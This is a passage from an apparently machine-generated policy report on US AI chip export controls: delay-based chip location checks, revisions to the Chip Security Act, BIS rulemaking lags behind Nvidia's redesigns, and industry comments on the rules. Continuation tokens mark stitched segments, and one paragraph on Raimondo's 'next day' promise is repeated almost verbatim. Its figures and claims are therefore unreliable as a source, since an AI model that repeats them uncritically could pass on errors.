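If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. It may be much closer, because cables seldom run straight, routers hold data briefly, and the chip needs time to calculate its signature. For example, a chip 600 kilometres away might be at the end of 900 kilometres of cable. The signal would then take 9 milliseconds for the round trip, and routers and circuits would add the other millisecond.

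These ordinary errors all make the chip seem further away than it is, so the true location stays inside the circle, but the circle can become too large to be useful. If the chip took 20 milliseconds to sign and the auditor didn't know that, the delay would add 2,000 kilometres to the radius. A full attestation that lasts 45 seconds is useless for timing, so the chip has to answer the timed challenge with a much quicker response.

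A circle can still be enough to show export officials whether a chip is outside China. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. The Chinese island province of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan. If the reply takes 15 milliseconds, the result depends on the signal speed assumed. The fibre speed gives a radius of 1,500 kilometres, which excludes Hainan. But radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, which gives a radius of 2,250 kilometres and doesn't exclude it. A regulation would have to state which speed applies.

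The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds at fibre speed, including the chip's processing time.

With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Engineers can shrink this area by estimating how far signals usually travel in a given time. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a study of how to locate cloud servers, describes an older system that measured delays between landmarks at known positions and fitted a line relating delay to distance. Researchers then used that line to estimate the distance to the target server. This estimate is usually more precise than the limit based on signal speed, which can only overstate the distance, but it relies on typical network conditions and can be too high or too low.

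If the evidence reaches a court, a fast reply can clear an honest customer, because it is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is in China, because the network may be slow. Unless a landmark close to China also gets a fast reply, officials have little more than a reason to investigate.

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that determined smugglers could distort the measurements or compromise the landmarks, but argue that a check is still useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. The check also can't detect chips that are switched off in a warehouse or in transit. Even so, they rate its effectiveness as high, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same method as having "relatively low precision". Both descriptions are fair, since a method can distinguish Malaysia from China without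 identifying a building.

A delay check works differently from GPS, which readers will probably think of when they hear "location tracking". A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals, usually to within a few metres, and others have to trust its report. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the signals are too weak to pass through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. In a delay check, the landmark makes the measurement, and the result is a region rather than an address.

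A delay check does not switch the chip off either. The chip responds to a query and keeps working whatever the result. A designer could build a chip that determines its own location and stops working in certain countries, an option that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also discusses. That would be an additional function with different risks for the owner.

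### Tests and estimates

The published evidence that this works on AI chips is thin. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s in which the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. This suggests that officials could rent landmarks instead of building them. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype rudimentary. Neither account gives an accuracy figure, so the demonstration shows that an H100 can take part in a delay check, but not how well the check would tell which of two countries a chip is in.

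A test on Nvidia's newer B200 used 169 measurement points on the public internet to place the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre, and it ruled out all 11 decoy sites. This is far more precise than necessary to distinguish Malaysia from China. However, the test covered only one server in one place, so it doesn't show how the method would perform across thousands of data centres with worse connections or uncooperative owners.

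The cost estimates also conflict. Transformer gives an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the same range to a study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, and add less than $1 million for developing the chips' software. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Brass and Aarne for setup and maintenance costs of less than $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmarks. At $25,000 a year each, 40 landmarks would cost $1 million a year. The lower figure may be the software estimate, mistaken for the total.

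Estimates of the time needed range from six months, in Transformer, to between two and four years, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The people who made these forecasts would not have to do the work. The main uncertainty is whether existing chips need only new software, as supporters believe, or a new design.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House a week later. Cotton's version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require each exported AI chip to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification", using techniques feasible when the Act becomes law.

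It defined a chip security mechanism as one enabled by software, firmware (a device's built-in software) or hardware, or as a "physical security mechanism". That definition could cover almost anything from a cryptographic key to a door lock. The drafters sensibly left the choice of technology to the Commerce Department, but an engineer who read "outfitted with" would probably picture a new component.

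Huizenga and his colleagues rewrote much of this. By July 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had extended the deadline to a year, listed examples of acceptable mechanisms and added a clause on kill switches. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to advance the bill. The committee approved a substitute for the original text, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on FastDemocracy, a legislative database. Huizenga then offered a further revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares that amendment with the original Chip Security Act.

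| Provision | Introduced in May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Mechanisms that implement location verification | A mechanism that enables reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year, with proposed regulations after 270 days |
| On-site inspections | Not mentioned | Listed as an acceptable mechanism |
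| Reports to BIS | Required when a licence holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | Optional, for cases where a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in order |
| Assessment of further mechanisms | Within one year, including ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Within two years, then annually for three years, with no mention of modifying chips |
| Kill switches | No clause | Nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require one |

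The amendment no longer requires anyone to verify a chip's location electronically. A company could comply through periodic inspections if the Commerce Department accepts them, and the department may set different requirements for different regions and companies. Under the amendment, the section also cannot be read as requiring physical changes to hardware for location checks.

Its list of acceptable mechanisms includes "periodic attestations" by a US-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable. The July 2025 draft used the word "certifications" instead. The next item, location verification by landmark servers, relies on attestation in the engineer's sense, which is a signed answer from a chip. An engineer could easily assume that "periodic attestations" are also signed answers from chips, but they are a company's statements that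 all its chips are accounted for. "Certifications" was the clearer word, though nothing suggests that the drafters confused the two meanings.

The amendment also changes the reporting provision. Licence holders would originally have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place. The amendment would let BIS require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip, which would include cases where a machine is off for repairs. If companies checked a million chips every day and one in a thousand failed to respond, BIS would get 1,000 reports a day, most of them about faults. The drafters seem to have foreseen this, because the amendment tells the Secretary to allow reasonable time for repairs.

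The amendment sets no numbers for "reliable verification" or "significant confidence". An engineer would want to know how often to check, how large an area is acceptable and how many false alarms officials will tolerate. An annual inspection and an hourly delay check could both satisfy the amendment, but the first might leave a missing chip undiscovered for nearly a year, while the second would raise an alarm within the hour. The drafters deliberately left these choices to the Commerce Department, so there is no misunderstanding yet, but one could arise if the department copies the words into its regulations without adding numbers.

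By November 2026 the Senate's defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved its inclusion in the final bill, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the Act had undergone minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and the President had to sign it, before the Act could become law.

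### One bill, several devices

Under the June amendment, a person who counts servers twice a year could be enough, but people who followed the bill in the news could have pictured several different devices. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes a requirement for "location trackers on some chips", which sounds like something attached to the chip. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen write in the Reuters article *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (2026) that chipmakers would have to "track the location" of their processors, which suggests that Nvidia would follow each one continuously. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that every chip leaving the country should be "tagged".

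Eastland's phrase, "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", is more accurate, but Eastland adds that the mechanism can prevent diversion. Inspections and delay checks can reveal that someone has moved a chip, but they can't stop anyone from moving it. They may deter smugglers if officials act on the information.

Supporters have been imprecise as well. On the eve of the committee vote, the lobbying group FDD Action's *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026) described the bill as requiring chip manufacturers to implement "technical security measures" to detect and prevent smuggling. The July 2025 draft already accepted inspections, which aren't technical measures in the usual sense and which manufacturers need not carry out. Some of this confusion comes from revisions to the bill, because a description that was correct in May 2025 would have been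 wrong a year later.

The dispute over feasibility also depends on which device people mean. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill's requirements as new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and a physicist by training, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company didn't confirm it.

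Both statements could be true. A company might easily run a program that answers a landmark server while doubting that the answers would be reliable across millions of chips. If Foster is right, though, the objection that compliance was unworkable was at best incomplete. The bill accepted inspections as well as electronic checks, and inspecting a data centre requires no new technology. Opponents had a stronger argument in July 2025, when a group of trade associations asked for a review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. The 2026 amendment similarly requires the Secretary to consult the industry and report to Congress within 210 days.

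### Backdoors and kill switches

The security objection is that others may exploit a mechanism built for the government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, which the US government designed in the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials obtain the keys. A flaw found in 1994 let users disable the government's access and keep the encryption, although the centre writes that it allowed unauthorised access through the government's backdoor. The comparison therefore supports the fear of intruders less well than it supports the centre's other objection, that location checks would be unreliable.

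A delay check doesn't need access to the customer's data or control of the chip. But it needs software on the chip that answers requests from outside, and every such connection can contain mistakes. Avellar and Grunewald propose reducing the risk by giving this software only a limited interface with the rest of the chip. Somebody would also hold a list of where the world's AI chips are, which thieves and foreign intelligence services would want. The bill's drafters accepted that the risk was real, since every version required the Secretary to examine whether further mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities.

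The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, overstates its protections in replying that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The clause it quotes is a rule of construction, which tells courts how to read the text. Under that clause, no one can read the Act as an order to require a mechanism, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", that hinders a chip's functions. The clause doesn't forbid Nvidia to build a kill switch, and the June amendment leaves the Commerce Department's other enforcement powers in place.

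"Geofencing" also has two meanings. The drafters apparently meant a function that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Smith, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a draft technical standard, uses "verifiable geofencing" to mean signed proof of where a program is running. A reader who applied that definition could think the clause excludes the location checks that the Act lists as acceptable. The words about hindering a chip's functions suggest the drafters meant the first sense, but a definition would have removed the doubt.

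Chinese officials had similar worries, and in the summer of 2025 they questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. Transformer links their concern to the bill. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and that it opposed both. Transformer points out that delay checks need neither. Nvidia's answer could therefore be true without settling whether a chip can help someone work out its location.

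China's concern had some basis in the original bill, which had no clause on kill switches and told officials to study ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips. The later revisions removed that instruction. But Foster has announced he will propose stricter legislation in 2027, under which an advanced processor would have to verify a licence before it could connect. A foreign buyer may reasonably wonder whether location-checking software would be the first step towards such a system. Better wording can't remove that worry, because it concerns what Congress might do next.

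### Nvidia's own tool

On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software verifies which chips a company has and where they are, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

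Nvidia had introduced the tool in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips' performance. Infobae reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the software could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia's location technology uses delays between the chips and Nvidia-run servers, as the H100 demonstration did. The November announcement makes it harder to argue that location checks are technically impossible.

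CBS News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is about as many as one very large cluster contains, and Nvidia sells millions of such chips. The new requirement also applies only to some of Nvidia's foreign customers, and a chip that a smuggler diverts before delivery may never appear in the system. An auditor therefore has to start with a complete list of the chips that Nvidia and the server builders have sold, and ask about any that don't report to the system.

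Auditors would also need a way to test the tool without relying on Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in a favorable result. They could choose which chips to check and when, issue their own challenges and compare the answers with delays measured from landmarks that neither Nvidia nor the customer controls. They would need Nvidia's error rates to know how many failures to expect from healthy chips. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting independent auditors, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that it has enough resources to do the audits alone.

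Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS inspect a sample of chips by selecting serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The disruption should be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia processors. If a tenth of a data centre's chips were missing, a request for 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Embassy staff would still have to confirm that each returned chip is genuine, because a serial number alone does not prove a chip's identity.

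Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using a chip. If a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the check will correctly place all of the chips in Malaysia. To enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access, auditors would have to compare the chips' identities and locations with the operator's customer contracts and records of who used which machines.

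## Chip design cycles and rulemaking cycles, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, chip products have usually changed faster than the rules governing them. Nvidia's first chip designed around the October 2022 limits became public about a month after the rule, and BIS took nearly a year to respond. Nvidia also released its own location tool during the 19 months Congress spent revising the Chip Security Act.

### Products and rules, date by date

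The table sets the main product events beside the legal ones.

| Date | Product event | Legal event | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2022 | | Letter requires Nvidia to get licences for the A100 and H100 | |
| 7 October 2022 | | First general rule on AI chips | 42 days after the letter |
| November 2022 | A800 becomes public | | 1 month after the rule |
| March 2023 | H800 becomes public | | 5 months after the rule |
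| 17 October 2023 | | Rule that covers the A800 and H800 | 375 days after the first rule, 11 months after the A800 |
| By 2 December 2023 | Nvidia has designed three more chips for China | | At most 46 days after the rule |
| 4 April 2024 | | BIS corrects the October 2023 rules | 170 days after their release |
| 2 December 2024 | | Rule on memory and chipmaking equipment | 412 days after the October 2023 rule |
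| 15–16 January 2025 | | AI Diffusion Rule; foundry rule, with corrected DRAM limits | 45 days from the first DRAM limits to the correction |
| 9 April 2025 | | Nvidia learns it needs licences for the H20 | At least 494 days after Nvidia designed it |
| 12 May 2025 | | BIS says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | 117 days after publication |
| 15 January 2026 | | Milder review for the H200 and MI325X | 26 months after Nvidia announced the H200 |
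| 19 November 2026 | | Remote-access rule; AI Diffusion Rule rescinded | 556 days after the May 2025 announcement |

Nvidia may have started making the A800 before the October 2022 rule was issued. It told Reuters that production began in the third quarter, which ended on 30 September by the calendar and on 30 October in Nvidia's accounts. A start before the rule is plausible because Nvidia already knew the terms from the August letter. According to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*, the letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. BIS used the same two-part test in the general rule, so Nvidia could start designing around it six weeks early.

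### Why a chip can change in weeks

A manufacturer can slow a finished chip quickly because it already switches off parts of most large chips. Few chips the size of an H100 are free of defects, so Nvidia put 144 processor blocks on each one and sells its fastest version with 132 working. During testing, the manufacturer finds the defective blocks and disconnects them by blowing electrical fuses on the chip. It can permanently disconnect good blocks or links in the same way, at almost no cost. The A800 probably needed only this kind of change, which Nvidia could apply to chips that the foundry had already produced.

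The H20 took more work. By most accounts it has 78 working blocks. At full speed, these would perform about 584 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but the H20 performs 148 trillion, so Nvidia must also have slowed each block to about a quarter of its full speed. Nvidia also fitted faster memory, which required a different package and more testing. Chinese customers began to receive the chip in 2024.

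A new chip design usually takes two to four years. Engineers choose an architecture, describe the circuits in code, simulate them for months to find mistakes, and then lay out billions of transistors. The foundry takes about three months to process the first wafers. If the chip has a serious fault, the engineers correct the layout and wait for new wafers.

Disabling features can only make a chip slower, so this option mainly helps companies that already have a very fast one. Nvidia could respond to each tighter limit by cutting down a design it had already paid for. A start-up with a single mid-range chip may have no performance to spare, and if a new limit falls just below that chip, the company may have to start another design.

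### Why a rule takes longer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't normally change a limit on its own. Its staff draft the change, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can object to it. If the rule counts as "significant", as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did, the White House budget office also reviews it, normally for up to 90 days. The departments may all accept that a chip falls below the limit and still disagree about whether to restrict it.

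BIS has issued rule changes in less than two months when the government had already decided what it wanted. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, and BIS issued the rule 38 days later. BIS corrected its DRAM limits in 45 days.

The remote-access rule took much longer. BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies could be a red flag, but it set no numerical limit for another 18 months. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the rule, and the company later reinstated him. The scandal may have hastened the rule, but the 132-page text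 was probably well under way by then.

### Interim rules and letters

An interim final rule saves months by skipping a proposal and a round of comments on it, but most of the people who might find a mistake first see the text when it is about to bind them or already does. BIS's April 2024 rule "corrects inadvertent errors" in the two rules it had released the previous October. The December 2024 rule took effect three days before it appeared in the Federal Register, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, though exporters had until 31 December to comply with some parts.

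An "is informed" letter is faster still. BIS can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. In a filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, Nvidia told investors that the requirement of 26 August 2022 was "effective immediately". The requirement put about $400 million of sales that quarter at risk.

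The letter also affected Nvidia's own development of the H100, part of which took place in China, though officials probably hadn't intended this. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* warned that the company might be unable to finish the chip. Within a week, the government had authorised the exports Nvidia needed to continue. Showing Nvidia a draft beforehand would probably have exposed the problem, but it would also have given Chinese customers time to place orders.

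BIS used the same method to bring part of its own rule into force early in October 2023. Most of the new chip controls were due to start in mid-November, but on 23 October, six days after the rule's release, the government told Nvidia that the controls on its main data-centre chips applied immediately.

The H20 letter of April 2025 covered that chip and any other Nvidia chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 formula includes neither quantity. Officials had found a way to describe what made the H20 useful, but they applied it through letters to individual companies. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308. A designer without a letter could still follow the published formula and might not know that the government now restricted chips based on memory bandwidth.

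Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use. Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reported in May that companies had largely shelved such chips for China, but by August the government had begun to license H20 sales. The government can quickly restrict or allow sales by letter, and a company that has to order silicon months ahead can't easily adjust to either change.

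The public knows about these letters mainly because Nvidia and AMD have to tell their shareholders about large losses. A private company could receive one without anyone else learning its terms. The November 2026 rule expands the practice. According to WilmerHale, BIS may now notify companies, individually or by amending the regulations, that they need a licence to export "specified" items to certain persons or destinations.

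### Notice before shipment

In October 2023 BIS also created a 25-day notification procedure to deal with redesigned chips. If it objected to a data-centre chip in the weaker class, 3A090.b, it could ask for a licence application without writing a new rule. In April 2024 BIS split the procedure in two, so that some exports no longer needed notice, according to Publicnow (2024). Exports to China still needed it.

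This should have caught chips designed to sit just below the main limit. But the class that required notice had its own limits, and Nvidia designed around those. The next table uses the published specifications of the three chips Nvidia prepared in late 2023.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Closest limit for 3A090.b | Margin below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3 percent |
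| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9 percent |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5 percent |

All three were outside the class, so Nvidia didn't have to notify BIS about any of them. Notification mainly gives officials early information about a product. They hardly needed it here, because SemiAnalysis published the specifications in November 2023, but they had not decided what to do about the chips.

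### "The very next day"

On 2 December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo criticised Nvidia at a defence conference for designing chips around the limits. If a company redesigned a chip to let China "do AI", she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). Nvidia had already responded to the October rule with three new chips (Bloomberg, 2023).

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the export rules, she would control it the next day. The government had taken about 11 months to control the A800 and seven to control the H800. It controlled the H20 494 days after her speech, under a different president. BIS could legally have kept her promise by sending Nvidia a letter the next morning.

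Her promise covered only chips that would let China "do AI." The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's speed for training, and officials may have decided that it didn't let China do AI in the sense that worried them. That view was reasonable in 2023 but harder to defend a year later. In December 2024, BIS restricted stacks of high-bandwidth memory because AI chips depend on them, but it exempted memory already packaged with a processor. China could therefore buy the H20, with its fast memory, for another four months.

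### The AI Diffusion Rule between announcement and repeal

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, and exporters were to comply with most of it from 15 May. Three days before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that it had told its officials not to enforce it, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. The rule's main requirements were in the regulations for 673 days, and BIS never enforced them.

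Exporters still had to follow the older chip controls. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) summarises these as licence requirements for exports to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. On 13 May 2025, BIS added guidance that included a warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US rules, as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

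Suppose an exporter wanted to sell 2,000 H100s to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent. In April 2025 the exporter needed no licence. From 15 May the text of the regulations required one, because the order came to 31.7 million TPP and the rule exempted only 26.9 million per customer per year. BIS had promised not to enforce that text, so the exporter could still ship without a licence. On 19 November 2026 Malaysia became one of the five newly controlled countries, and the same order needed a licence again.

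That exporter could at least rely on a clear announcement. Exporters found it harder to tell whether they could still use the parts of the rule that helped them. One part exempted shipments to companies that make or test chips, such as a packaging plant in Vietnam, from the licence that the older controls would otherwise require. The exemption was still printed in the regulations, but BIS had disowned the rule that created it. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which elements remained valid. BIS decided in November 2026 to keep this exemption, so a company that had stopped using it in the meantime had been unnecessarily cautious.

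### Ignorance, planning or disagreement

There are two common explanations for the delay between a new chip and the rule that covers it. One is that rule writers don't know how cheaply a manufacturer can modify a chip. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributes some of the gaps in the 2022 rule to "technocratic blind spots" and says BIS failed to anticipate how easily companies could get around the limit on connection speed. This explanation fits the A800 well, because anyone who knew about fuses would have expected a version with slower links within weeks. CSIS goes too far in suggesting that sellers could market chips with adjustable speeds, because the rule covered links that were "programmable" to a higher speed.

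The government took longest to act on the H20, even though it knew more by then than it had during earlier delays, so ignorance doesn't explain the wait. By December 2023, officials had seen Nvidia redesign two chips, the Commerce Secretary had publicly complained about the redesigns, and anyone could look up the specifications of the next three.

The other explanation is that law has to change slowly so that companies can plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) reports that sales abroad make up more than 80 percent of the US industry's total, and that companies use that income to pay for research and factories. A designer who must commit to a chip three years before selling it has a good argument for stable limits.

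But a company can plan around a rule only after seeing the text, and BIS has usually left little time between release and effect. The letters took effect immediately. The chip controls of October 2022 started 14 days after release, and most of the foundry rule started 15 days after publication. The November 2026 rule took effect four days after release, though data centres with existing Chinese customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies 120 days, but BIS abandoned it three days before that period ended. Almost all of the delay came before publication, while officials were deciding what to do. Among companies making plans, that delay helped only those that wanted to sell the uncontrolled chip.

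Raimondo offered a third explanation in the same speech, saying that BIS was dramatically underfunded given how hard China was trying to evade the controls (The Washington Times, 2023). More engineers would help BIS find weak limits before publishing them. They would have made less difference to the H20, since writing a letter about one chip takes few people.

Disagreement about policy best explains the timing. The government acted within weeks when it had decided on its aim, but took more than a year when officials had to weigh chip sales against national security. Ignorance of chip design explains why BIS had to correct the 2022 rule, and perhaps accounts for a few months of the wait for that correction.

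### Scheduled revision and moving limits

Raimondo said in October 2023 that BIS would probably update the rules at least once a year. The three main rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 came out roughly a year apart, so a formal annual schedule would have changed little. Nvidia needed at most 46 days to design three chips around the 2023 limits, and under an annual review it could have sold them for most of a year before the next update. A review every three months would better match the pace of new chips, but BIS would have to get the departments to agree four times a year. In the 1990s, notification levels were out of date almost as soon as they took effect because of waiting periods.

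A schedule could still help if it set the date of each decision but not the result. For example, BIS might have to publish either a new limit or a reason for keeping the old one every six months. Officials would then find it harder to leave the status of a chip like the H20 undecided, and companies would know when to expect a change.

Other proposals would tie the limit to the chips on the market. The Export Administration Act of 1979 already allowed regulations to raise performance levels every year as products became obsolete. The US government turned away from this approach shortly before the first AI chip rule. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the old "sliding scale", which kept the United States a couple of generations ahead, was no longer enough, and that the country should seek as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit follows from that aim,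 because China falls further behind as American chips improve. Drafters who left the number at 4,800 may therefore have done so deliberately.

In January 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau statement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The rule he announced raised the level of chip that might be licensed for export to China, but it set new fixed limits and included no method for updating them.

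BIS could update the limit by formula. The limit of 4,800 TPP was about 30 percent of the H100's 15,832. If BIS had set it at 30 percent of the TPP of the fastest Nvidia chip on sale, the limit would have risen to about 10,800 with the B200 and 16,200 with the B300. Companies could then have exported the H100 and H200, both at about 15,800, to China without a licence.

Much of that last increase would have had little to do with training, because it came from the B300's extra 4-bit hardware. A moving limit based on TPP would have counted this as general progress and lifted controls on older chips that are still very good at 16-bit work. It would also have let the largest chipmaker raise its own export limit by launching a faster product.

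John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a different reference point in 2025. Under his "rolling technical threshold", China could buy chips slightly better than the best it can mass-produce. This would remove Nvidia's influence over the limit and address the industry's argument that refusing to sell a chip achieves little if China can make its equal. But exporters can't look up China's best chip in a datasheet, so someone would have to estimate how fast Chinese chips are and how many the factories can produce, partly from secret intelligence, and publish a number. The departments would have to agree on that estimate each time, and Chinese companies would have a reason to understate their output if they wanted to keep American chips out, or exaggerate it if they wanted to buy better ones.

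## Working practices that caught errors

A limit can contain a wrong unit or an undefined word, however quickly BIS issues it. Someone has to notice the mistake, and BIS has to accept that it is one. Engineers and lawyers work together on this in several ways, and there is much better evidence that some of them work than others.

### Requests and the rules that followed

Public comments provide the clearest record, because anyone can compare a dated request with the next version of the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association has filed the most detailed comments, and three of its requests had quite different results.

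The October 2022 rule required a licence for goods that would help a Chinese company make chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a list of such equipment that included masks (the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print each layer of a chip) and the blank plates they are made from. In January 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS it doubted the agency had meant to cover them, since a mask isn't equipment in the usual sense. It named four entries and asked BIS to exclude them if it had included them by accident.

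Nine months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded all four entries in its next rule on this equipment, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). But one entry, 3B991.b.2, covers some lithography machines as well as the masks and blanks the association had mentioned. Another covers blanks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which manufacturers use for the most advanced chips. In April 2024, BIS wrote that it had excluded the EUV items and the machines unintentionally, and it narrowed the exclusion. BIS had probably adopted the association's list without checking everything in it, so the request for clarity fixed one problem but caused another.

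Even the correction was unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that month that BIS's explanation left ordinary masks (3B001.g) out of the narrowed exclusion, but the binding text kept them in. BIS also wrote "EUV masks" for an entry that covers only mask blanks. Engineers consider these different products, because a blank has no pattern and can become a mask for any chip.

In January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association sent BIS its second request, about the 25-day notification procedure for less powerful chips. One notice could cover "multiple exports", but the association couldn't tell whether that meant exports to one buyer, of one product or under one purchase order. BIS answered 78 days later that the exports must go to the same end user, consist of the same items, and stay within the quantity and value in the notice. An exporter that gives notice of 10,000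 gaming cards can therefore ship 4,000 in June and 6,000 in September, but needs a new notice to ship any more.

BIS only partly answered a related question about how to calculate that quantity. Customers often order a few samples first, so the exporter doesn't know how many chips they will eventually buy. The association asked whether exporters should estimate sales over six months or two years. BIS allowed estimates but set no period, so two exporters with identical customers could still give very different numbers. The association asked again on 29 April.

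BIS didn't answer the third request in the April rule. The treatment of a chip can depend on whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres, so the association asked BIS to define "data centre". It suggested "a facility that provides shared access to applications and data", using complex networks, computers and storage. That would include the server room of a small hospital. When the association repeated the request in April, it added that the facility should reach a certain level of computing capability, but it didn't propose a number. BIS may have ignored the definition because it wasn't very good.

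Public comments on a rule need checking as carefully as the rule itself. In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that BIS had accidentally left the words "specially designed" out of 3D992.b, an entry for software that engineers use to combine several dies in one package. It quoted a passage from the rule's preamble as proof of BIS's intention, but that passage lists 3D992.a among the paragraphs BIS was amending and doesn't mention 3D992.b. The association was more convincing when it warned that, without those words, the entry might cover general-purpose design software that has little to do with advanced chips.

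These exchanges show that comments can change a rule within months. Comments are less reliable for finding errors that benefit the commenter. In 2023, for example, the association did not mention the limit on connection speed, which its members could design around.

### What BIS corrected in April 2024

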